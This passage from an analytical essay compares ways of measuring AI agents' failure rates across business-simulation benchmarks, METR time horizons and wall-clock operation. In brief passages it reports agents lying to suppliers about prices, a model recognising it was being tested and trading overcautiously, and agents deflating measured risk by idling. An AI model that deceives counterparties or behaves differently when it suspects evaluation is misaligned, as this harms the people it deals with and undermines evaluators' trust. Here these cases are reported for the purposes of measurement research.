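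Payment delays are another risk that follows the calendar. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models each ran an online store for a simulated year, five times. After the agent ships an order, the platform holds the payment for nine days, and the agent must then withdraw the money before using it to pay bills. In one example, the agent bought 40 units of a product and received the first cash from them on day 16. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before the platform had released any revenue. Bankruptcy requires ten overdrawn mornings in a row, so both had run out of money by day 8. Measured in steps, the two failures could appear far apart if one agent had made many more calls in its first week.

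Ten of the 90 runs in E-Commerce Bench went bankrupt. The other 80 lasted a total of 29,200 simulated days, so the average hazard is about three bankruptcies per 10,000 simulated days. That average describes few of the models well. Qwen3.5-Plus went bankrupt in four of its five runs, three other models went bankrupt in two runs each, and the remaining 14 never did.

Some simulations also include shocks at particular points in the calendar. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) tests agents in EnterpriseArena, where the agent is the finance chief of a small lender for up to 132 months and faces three successive economic crises. The paper gives the share of runs that reach months 32, 59 and 112, as well as the share that finish. Unlike a single bankruptcy rate, these four points on a survival curve help show which crisis did the most damage.

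*CEO Arena* (2026) reports a bankruptcy rate for each agent from 216 companies, each operating for up to 500 days. But those companies competed in only 27 markets, and one company's collapse can help or hurt its rivals, so the 216 outcomes provide less information than 216 separate runs would.

### An agent that sets its own pace

The main argument against simulated days is that the agent partly controls how fast they pass. By the conversion rule, an agent's hazard per day is its hazard per message multiplied by its messages per day. If two agents have the same hazard per message, but one uses 60 messages a day, like the short Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, and the other uses nine, the first agent's hazard per day is nearly seven times as high.

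An agent can survive for a long time by doing nothing. The $500 in Vending-Bench covers the daily fee for 250 days, so an agent that only skipped days would go bankrupt after about 260. No model in the 2025 test lasted that long. When Backlund and Petersson removed the fee for GPT-4o mini, its sales didn't increase, and it got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. Without a fee, an idle agent can't go bankrupt, and every day it skips lowers the measured failure rate.

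Waiting carries some risk when the business needs attention. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, the platform cancels any order that the agent leaves unshipped for two days, which damages the store's reputation. An agent that skips days may make fewer bad decisions but lose more business through neglect.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket in which a day ends only when the agent calls a tool to end it. The agent can make any number of other calls first. The published results cover the longest run by each of seven models, with a limit of 180 days. Multiplying the daily averages by the number of days lets us measure the same runs on three time scales.

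| Model | Simulated days | Direct tool calls | Tokens in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 180, censored | 3,080 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180, censored | 4,180 | 92 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 3,430 | 68 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | 1,360 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71 | 1,410 | 49 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | 2,250 | 63 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 550 | 8 |

GLM-5.1 and Grok-4.3 lasted almost the same number of days, but GLM-5.1 made four times as many calls and used more than seven times as many tokens. GLM-5.1 failed 13 days earlier than MiniMax-M2.5, but after making more calls and using more tokens.

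GPT-5.5 clearly outlasted GLM-5.1 in simulated days, but we can't tell which would have lasted longer in tokens, because the test stopped GPT-5.5 after 32 million tokens, before it failed, and GLM-5.1 didn't fail until 63 million. Including the calls that GPT-5.5 made from inside scripts would raise its total number of calls from about 3,080 to 19,200.

Because Zhang and colleagues selected each model's longest run, these figures can't be used to estimate hazard rates. The starting budget of 30,000 covers 50 days of rent at 600 a day, so surviving 58 days is less impressive than it sounds.

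Fan and colleagues limit each working day to 600 simulated minutes. Checking a balance takes 10 minutes and sending a message takes 30, so 20 messages fill the day. An agent can still skip to the next day at any time, and the number of turns used to complete the year varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 432 turns, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628.

Neither model went bankrupt in its five runs, so each has 1,825 simulated days of exposure without a failure. If the hazard is constant, the 95% upper limit on it is about three divided by the exposure, or 0.0016 per day for both models. The limit per turn is 0.0014 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.00023 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash's limit is about six times lower only because it took six times as many turns to complete the same number of days.

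### A fixed year with a variable number of messages

*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to Vending-Bench, fixes the number of simulated days instead of the number of messages. Every run lasts one simulated year unless the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds.

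The limit now distorts hazards per message instead of hazards per day, because surviving runs all end on the same day but at different message counts. Andon Labs reports an output of 60 to 100 million tokens per run. That would be at least 10,000 tokens per message, so the figure may include text the model reads as well as text it writes.

In mid-November 2026, the average final balance was $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon, $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $9,628 for Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked twelfth, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All of these are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, as quoted by the research group Epoch AI.

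The balances measure profit, not time to failure. Andon Labs reports that the top models use tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. So the long decline in activity that was common in 2025 probably explains little of the difference between today's leading models.

A low balance can also result from excessive caution. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test, remembered the paper about it and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy had been staged. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the low score. A model that trades this cautiously could earn little and still be very unlikely to go bankrupt.

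A model's best result can also hide a high risk of failure. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol turned $1 million into $11.31 million in its best run, the second-highest result of any model. Its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190.

Cost limits how many failures testers can observe. A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so testers can run nearly eight years with Sol for the price of one with Astra.

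Analysts can also use the simulated calendar to date misconduct. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier false information about prices on day 6 of one run and on day 200 in another example. Grok 4.7 did the same on day 303. To estimate a hazard rate for the first lie to a supplier, an analyst would need the date of that lie in every run that contained one. But an agent that negotiates more often has more opportunities to lie each day, so a rate per negotiation would probably give a fairer comparison of honesty.

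## The time a human would need for the task

The time a skilled person would need for a task is the same for every model and scaffold, because testers determine it separately from the agent's run. Failure rates per step, token or simulated day depend on how the agent behaves. It can lower its rate per step by checking a progress bar, per token by resending its history, or per simulated day by skipping to the next morning.

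METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, according to a fitted curve.

### From human times to a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2.33 hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert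 estimates or times from its own quality checks.

Each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success S(t) from the logarithm of the human task time t:

log(S(t) / (1 − S(t))) = α + γ·log₂ t.

Because longer tasks are harder, γ is negative. The same curve can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β = −γ/ln 2 determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. With a horizon of four hours and a slope β of 1, an agent would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

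The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, but it doesn't report the agents' exact times because these vary with the provider and setup.

An agent's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

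### The range of reliable measurement

METR has warned since May 2026 that its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates below that limit can also be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the best models now solve nearly all of it.

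METR published new results in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the original suite. The hazard analyses below all use METR's earlier tasks and models that have since been replaced.

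Time horizons are also hard to measure at high success rates. One of the method's main developers writes for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The share of broken tasks would have to be well below 1%. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Errors in the human times

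METR counts only successful human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Dropping the failed attempts makes a task look shorter than it is, because a person who gives up after eight hours would have needed longer than that to finish (a censored observation).

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR (2026) also found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, with its old and new task suites.

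Other choices also change the horizons. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen the human times by about 25%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The set of tasks has a larger effect. In Zhao's fits, GPT-5's horizon is 121 minutes with the first suite and 241 minutes with the second.

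If the estimated human times are wrong by the same factor for every task, comparisons between agents suffer little. For example, if people needed twice as long as estimated for every task, each agent's failure rate per human-minute would halve and the ranking would stay the same. Errors that vary with task length are more serious because they can make a constant hazard look as if it rises or falls. They are a concern here because, as Cotra notes, the times for longer tasks are more often guesses.

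### A half-life for agents

METR's curve shows success falling as tasks get longer, so it is natural to read it as a survival curve with human-minutes as the clock. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest such reading, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need. Success then declines exponentially with the length of the task:

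S(t) = e^(−λt) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

Here λ is the hazard per human-minute, and T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work can't simply do two days' work, since its chance of getting through both days is only 25%.

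This pattern would arise, for example, if each task were a long chain of subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. How finely the chain is divided doesn't matter, so one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute subtasks that all have to succeed. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The constant-hazard model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic curve, with one free parameter instead of two, but he did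 not test this formally.

A constant hazard didn't fit the results for people as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 0.4% chance on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also suggested that the graph pooled people of different abilities, which would make the hazard appear to fall even if each person's was constant. In a footnote, he raised the possibility of a similar effect for agents, since some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time.

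### A falling hazard, and two curves that fit equally well

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible survival curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve is

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ is the shape (1 for a constant hazard, lower for a falling one, higher for a rising one). Every model had a shape below 1. The best models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at about 0.37. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their shapes were no different. Hamilton read this as a sign that agents get more reliable as a task goes on and that people do so more strongly, while warning that long tasks also tend to be difficult ones and that the data can't separate the two.

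Twelve days later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard. He was persuaded by the shape parameter being significantly below 1 for every model, not by the better fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. But this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because all the models attempted largely the same tasks. If some of those tasks are much harder than others of the same length, every model's pooled hazard will tend to fall.

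If the shape parameter is lower, the agent does better than a constant hazard predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

| Invented agent with a four-hour horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 24-minute tasks | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 33% |
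| Success on 16-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

The Weibull and log-logistic columns are almost the same at eight and 16 hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord puts this factor at about 20 in the fits to METR's data.

The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven, while a combined analysis slightly favored the log-logistic. The two curves give nearly equal horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information is. Hamilton estimates that testers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell them apart at failure rates around 0.01%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes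 that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Anyone who needs that level of reliability should measure it directly on the tasks in question, because an estimate from the wrong curve could be off by a factor of 20.

### What a horizon curve can't show

Ord and Hamilton both tried to learn how risk changes during a task. Zhao shows that we can't determine this from the horizon curve, however precisely METR measures it.

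Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.002 per human-minute on half of all tasks and 0.02 on the other half. It would complete 59% of one-hour tasks, 44% of two-hour tasks and 31% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, squaring 59% would predict 35% at two hours, and squaring 44% would predict 19% at four hours. The agent beats both predictions because a larger share of its successes comes from the easy half as tasks get longer. An analyst who missed this could conclude that the agent's hazard falls as it works. A mix of fast and slow runs had the same effect on hourly hazards.

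With the right mix of tasks, the imitation is exact. If the hazards of different tasks follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h, averaging the tasks' survival curves gives

S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

which is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. Zhao proves that every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can arise from tasks with constant hazards.

To cover rising and falling hazards as well, Zhao gives each task a cumulative hazard of Z × (t/s)^k, where Z is how hard the task is for its length and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. A log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k ≥ β. A slope of 0.8 could therefore come from a hazard that falls within each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). Hamilton's Weibull shapes have the same limitation, so a pooled shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6.

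A log-logistic curve is compatible with constant hazards when its slope is 1 or less or, equivalently, when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at that limit, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

The pooled curves are still useful, because Hamilton's fit gives a reasonable estimate of how often an agent will complete a randomly chosen eight-hour task from the same mix. But the fit doesn't show whether an agent's failure rate has fallen by the time it is halfway through a task.

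### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of one task share its difficulty, so how much they agree provides information that the horizon curve lacks. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

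Zhao turns this agreement into a test. Suppose an agent attempts a one-hour task twice. The chance that both runs succeed depends on twice that task's cumulative hazard over one hour. If the hazard is constant within the task, a two-hour version would have the same total hazard. The share of one-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should then equal the share of two-hour tasks on which a single run succeeds.

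If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour adds less risk than the first, and a single run needs a task longer than two hours to collect the same total. If the hazard rises, a shorter task is enough. In Zhao's model,

P(two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

The single run's task must be twice as long if k is 1, four times as long if k is 0.5, and 1.41 times as long if k is 2. The table below applies the formula to an invented agent with a slope of 0.8 on tasks at its 50% horizon.

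| Hazard within a task | k | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% |

The horizon curve is the same in all three rows. The differences in the last column are only a few percentage points, so detecting them takes many tasks and runs.

Based roughly on METR's description, suppose that GPT-5 always completes a third of the tasks near its horizon, never completes another third, and completes the rest half the time. Two runs would then both succeed on about 42% of the tasks (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4). With GPT-5's fitted slope of about 1.1, a constant hazard would give 32%. The 42% figure suggests a rising hazard, but it may be an overestimate, because an agent that succeeds in all of its few runs on a task might still fail it occasionally.

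Merlet Echavarría (2026) measured how much shorter a task must be for a model to have a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs, rather than in a single run. Averaged over models, it had to be 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, whereas a constant hazard would require it to be four times shorter. The smaller factor supports a rising hazard, but it comes from the same METR runs that Zhao used, so it is not independent evidence.

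### The results on METR's data

Zhao analyzed METR's two public releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and tens of thousands of runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Zhao estimated 1/k for each model. The average hazard falls within a task when 1/k is above 1 and rises when it is below 1.

No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. The repeated runs therefore provide no evidence of the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred, but they don't rule it out for every model, since many intervals include 1.

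Many of the results for the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, suggest a rising hazard. The older release has five such models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how many of the strongest models had an interval entirely below 1.

| Data used | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
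| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | too few tasks | 0 of 6 |

If a server problem spoils every run that METR launched one afternoon, those runs will fail together for a reason unrelated to the task, and the extra agreement will look like a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches guards against this error. All five models in the first release pass this stricter test, with estimates of 1/k between 0.24 and 0.43. Problems that persist across batches could still distort the results, as could repeating hard tasks more often than easy ones.

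The bottom two rows are the most troubling. In the second release, nine of ten strong models appear to have rising hazards when the analysis includes all the tasks, but none do when it includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions or only tasks with estimated times. Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, which explains some of the change, but the estimates also change. The median 1/k across all eligible models is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times.

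Zhao suggests two possible causes without settling on either. The first is that tasks with measured times and tasks with estimated times may follow different success curves and be concentrated at different lengths. If so, pooling them can shift the estimate in either direction. The second is error in the human times, although random measurement errors make 1/k look too large, which would hide a rising hazard rather than create one.

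So the claim that hazards fall over the course of a task has lost its main support. The case for rising hazards is still tentative. It is strongest for five models from 2025 and depends on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data.

### Is a long task a short one continued?

All of these readings, including Zhao's, describe risk during a task only if a task that takes a person eight hours behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another seven. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption, because they don't include the same task at different lengths.

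The assumption could easily be wrong. An eight-hour programming task may require a consistent design across many files, while a one-hour task may need only a local fix, so the eight-hour task could be harder from its first minute. A k above 1 would then mean that difficulty grows faster than human time across tasks, and the hazard within each task could still be constant or falling.

Zhao recommends separating the two explanations by testing agents repeatedly on each of several opening portions of the same task, each longer than the last. Inserting errors would also help show whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. Success dropped steeply on the HORIZON benchmark's lengthened robot tasks, which fits a rising hazard, but those tasks also introduced new kinds of error.

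### Human time as a clock

The main advantage of human task time is that the agent can't inflate it. GPT-5.5 used twelve times as many tokens per run in one scaffold as in another, but a four-hour task counts as four human-hours in both. Retries, idle turns and a slow server don't change the denominator either. If two agents attempt the same tasks, the one that fails less often has the lower rate per human-hour. The unit also makes sense to employers, who know roughly what four hours of a programmer's work costs.

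However, human task time is a single value for the whole task, so it doesn't meet Duchesne's definition of a clock, which has a reading at every moment of a run. For example, no human-minute corresponds to an agent's hundredth tool call. If the agent fails an eight-hour task, METR's pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether it went wrong in the first hour of work or the last. Zhao therefore has to infer the hazard within a task by comparing different tasks. The conversion rule doesn't help, because nobody knows how fast human-minutes pass at each step.

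Testers could assign human times to intermediate milestones, which would give a few measurements during the task. But an agent may do the parts in a different order, or write in one attempt what a person would build up gradually.

Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks hardly got harder for the models between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If every task had the same constant hazard per human-minute, a 30-minute task would have 15 times the cumulative hazard of a 2-minute one.

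Rates differ even more between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. On Ord's model, the same agent's hazard per human-minute would be 40 to 100 times higher for visual computer use. In the SWE-Lancer test, OpenAI found no relationship between a model's success rate and the price of a freelance task, which should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. Failures per human-hour are therefore comparable only when measured on the same mix of tasks.

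#### One long task or a thousand short ones

METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide up the work without talking to each other. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

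On Ord's constant-hazard model, the two kinds of work carry the same risk of at least one failure, but the consequences of a failure differ. An agent that solves each problem with 99% probability will get about 990 out of 1,000 right, but it has only a 0.004% chance of getting them all right. Getting 990 right is a good result when the problems are separate, but when each step depends on the last, the first mistake could ruin everything after it. A failure rate per human-hour should therefore state whether it counts wrong answers or ruined projects.

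#### Work without an agreed length

Many jobs people want to give agents have no natural human task time. METR points out that a three-year time horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the project entirely alone. METR's tasks at the time involved no interaction with a person, so results on those tasks couldn't show which meaning was correct.

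Open-ended tasks also lack a clear moment of failure. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. To calculate a failure rate from these grades, a researcher would have to choose a pass mark, and a small change in that mark could turn most of the failures into successes.

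Even when failure is clearly defined, human task time is a poor scale for the failure rate of an agent that monitors a computer system. A person would need the whole night to cover a night shift whether nothing happened or twenty alarms went off, but the agent has far more chances to fail on the busy night.

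## Wall-clock time

The owner of an agent that covers a night shift has to decide who will be on call and how often to check the agent's work, and a failure rate per hour of real time is the most convenient for this. It is also the easiest rate to change by accident, because much of an agent's elapsed time has little to do with its decisions.

### Where the time goes

An agent's elapsed time has several parts, and different people and machines control them.

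| Part | What happens | What mainly determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| Model computation | The model reads its input and writes its output | Hardware, the model's size, the amount of text |
| Queueing | A request waits for a free server | The provider's load |
| Tool execution | A search, test or calculation runs | The tool, its machine and what the agent asked for |
| Start-up and overhead | The scaffold prepares the workspace and passes data along | The scaffold |
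| Waiting | The agent needs an approval, a reply or an event | Other people and the outside world |
| Idling | Nothing is pending, or the agent is asleep | The scaffold's schedule and the agent |

The agent's competence affects how much text it writes, which tools it calls and some of its idle time. It has almost no effect on the other contributors to wall-clock time.

The share of time each part takes varies widely. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), model computation took 71% to 98% of the running time. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), it took 40% to 45%, while start-up took 31% to 48% and tools took 13% to 24%. Much of this difference depends on whether start-up time is included. Without it, tools took an average of 20% of the time for one of the two models in *AgentCgroup* and 35% for the other, which leaves 65% to 80% for model computation. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*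 (2026), which covers a wider range of uses, parts other than the language model took most of the time in five of the ten applications. In one of those five, running experiments took 90%.

Individual tool calls also vary widely in duration. In *SPORK* (2026), the median web search took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took about 70 seconds or more.

These shares determine how much a faster server changes an hourly failure rate. Suppose an agent's hazard per step is constant and its provider doubles the speed of the model. If model computation takes 98% of the time, the agent completes 96% more steps per hour, so its hourly hazard almost doubles. The hourly hazard rises by only 5% if model computation takes 10% of the time.

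### The same work at different speeds

METR doesn't report how long agents take because that time depends on the provider and the setup. Delays also lengthen METR's own evaluations. The roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. With the checks that follow, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

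Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) report both timings and the number of tool calls in *MuninAI*. Their system answers scientists' questions using a research group's own collection of papers. They gave three open models the same 199 biology questions, once directly and once inside an agent loop with tools for searching and reading.

| Model | Time for a direct answer | Time in the agent loop | Tool calls in the loop | Correct in the loop |
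|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 15.7 s | 67.0 s | 7.3 | 87% |
| Qwen3.8 | 8.0 s | 157.3 s | 6.9 | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4 s | 29.3 s | 8.8 | 56% |

The loop took between four and twenty times as long as a direct answer. Fischer and colleagues attribute the running times mainly to the model and how they served it. Qwen3.8 ran on two graphics cards that also handled requests from the group's users, while each of the other models had its own card. Qwen3.8 was the faster of the two Qwen models at answering directly but the slower in the loop, so a speed test on single calls would have predicted the wrong order for the loop.

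The two Qwen models answered equally well and made about the same number of tool calls. If every question a model didn't answer correctly counts as a failure, both have about 1.8 failures per 100 tool calls. Per hour of running time, Qwen3.6 has 7.0 failures and Qwen3.8 has 2.9. Qwen3.8 appears more than twice as safe per hour only because it took longer.

Time limits have the opposite effect because slow agents can fail by running out of time, as probably happened in some SWE-Marathon runs. Speed can also affect measures of progress. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) plots agents' scores against elapsed time on 134 difficult tasks, in runs of 12 to 72 hours, and reports that the speed at which agents learn from their surroundings has doubled about every three months. Some of this trend could come from faster computing, because an agent that learned the same amount per step would appear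 to learn twice as fast if its server ran twice as many steps per hour.

### Failures that arrive by the calendar

The best argument for wall-clock time is that some causes of failure depend on it. Logins expire, websites change their layout, providers retire models or suffer outages, and information goes out of date. These are external hazards, meaning their timing doesn't depend on how many steps the agent takes. Some, such as outages, happen at random and have a rate per hour, while others, such as the expiry of a password, happen on a fixed date.

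External hazards such as outages make a slower job more likely to fail, even when the work is the same. A job that takes 50 hours on a busy server is exposed to outages for five times as long as the same job finished in ten.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) lists ways an agent can stop working properly without anyone editing it, including model updates, changed tool interfaces, stale search indexes, expired permissions and the departure of the person responsible for the agent. In the legal department of a large aerospace company, somebody asked how the staff would find out if their agent stopped working, and nobody knew. Levy and Berger tested their remedy, a program that audits agents, on six scenarios they wrote themselves, so the paper helps with deciding what to count but gives no failure rates.

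#### Cases with dates

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that has run continuously on one computer since early March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal, about one every two and a half days. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, the operating system was blocking backups because a scheduled program lacked a permission. In another, the gateway that carried the assistant's messages was down for nine hours, and three separate alarms failed.

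Many of these failures came from mistakes in the software around the models rather than from external hazards, and some had both kinds of cause. For example, an evening summary failed two days in a row because a backup provider's free quota had run out. The assistant's own daytime jobs had used up the quota, so a busier agent would have reached the limit sooner.

The count of 22 isn't a total failure rate either, because Wu left out crashes that were obvious at once and couldn't count failures that were still hidden in June. People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output, so how long a failure lasted depended largely on when somebody looked. If an owner checks once a week, a failure that happens at a random time and needs a person to notice it will go unnoticed for three and a half days on average. Owners can't plan those checks from a rate per step or per token,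 so they need a rate in real time.

Model updates can also be dated. On 25 August 2026, Fischer and colleagues switched their live service from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8, and they found no loss of accuracy in tests. They had more trouble with gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, which scored 47% at first and 56% after two repairs. One fixed garbled tool names that had led the model to make faulty calls, and the other fixed scoring software that had rejected correct answers because of their format.

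Wall-clock time can mean either the date or the hours since a run began. A change of model reaches every running agent on the same day, whether the agent has been working for an hour or a month. Failures caused by the change would therefore form a spike when plotted against the date, but would be scattered when plotted against hours since the start. Failures with a shared cause are also not independent, so an outage that stops 100 runs is only one observation about outages.

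#### From an outage to a failure

*EdgeBench* measured how often problems at the provider interrupted its runs, per hour of active running time. GPT-5.4 had substantially more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours. ByteDance Seed argues that a long test should include such problems because agents in real use will face them. Including them is reasonable for a customer choosing a service, but not for a comparison of the models' judgement. The rise after six hours is also odd if the causes were purely external, since an outage shouldn't depend on how long a run has lasted. Many runs may have started together and encountered the same period of provider problems, or long runs may put more strain on the provider.

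An external event leads to a failure only if the agent can't recover from it:

failures per hour = external events per hour × chance of not recovering.

The second factor does depend on the agent and the scaffold. In the MuninAI tests, Qwen3.6 had at least one tool call fail on 84 of the 199 questions and still answered all 84, though not always correctly. When Fischer and colleagues deliberately disrupted the search tools, the average number of calls per question rose from 8.6 to between 13.9 and 16.1. An outage can therefore lower an agent's failure rate per step by adding steps.

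Two recent tests build external events into the environment. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), agents look after a computer system while faults arrive on a schedule modelled on real operations. The faults intensify over time and often overlap. An agent can't reduce their number by working slowly. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100.

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays weeks of real news, market prices and social media posts. The agent sleeps most of the time and has to wake when there is something to do, such as meeting a deadline a few hours after an event. On two tasks that required a web browser, agents that chose how long to sleep sometimes skipped whole days of work. They did much better when the scaffold woke them through scheduled jobs, so a missed deadline can be the fault of the scaffold as well as the model. The test's clock moves only while the agent waits, so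 a slow server can't cause a missed deadline in the test, though it could in real operation.

### Agents in real operation

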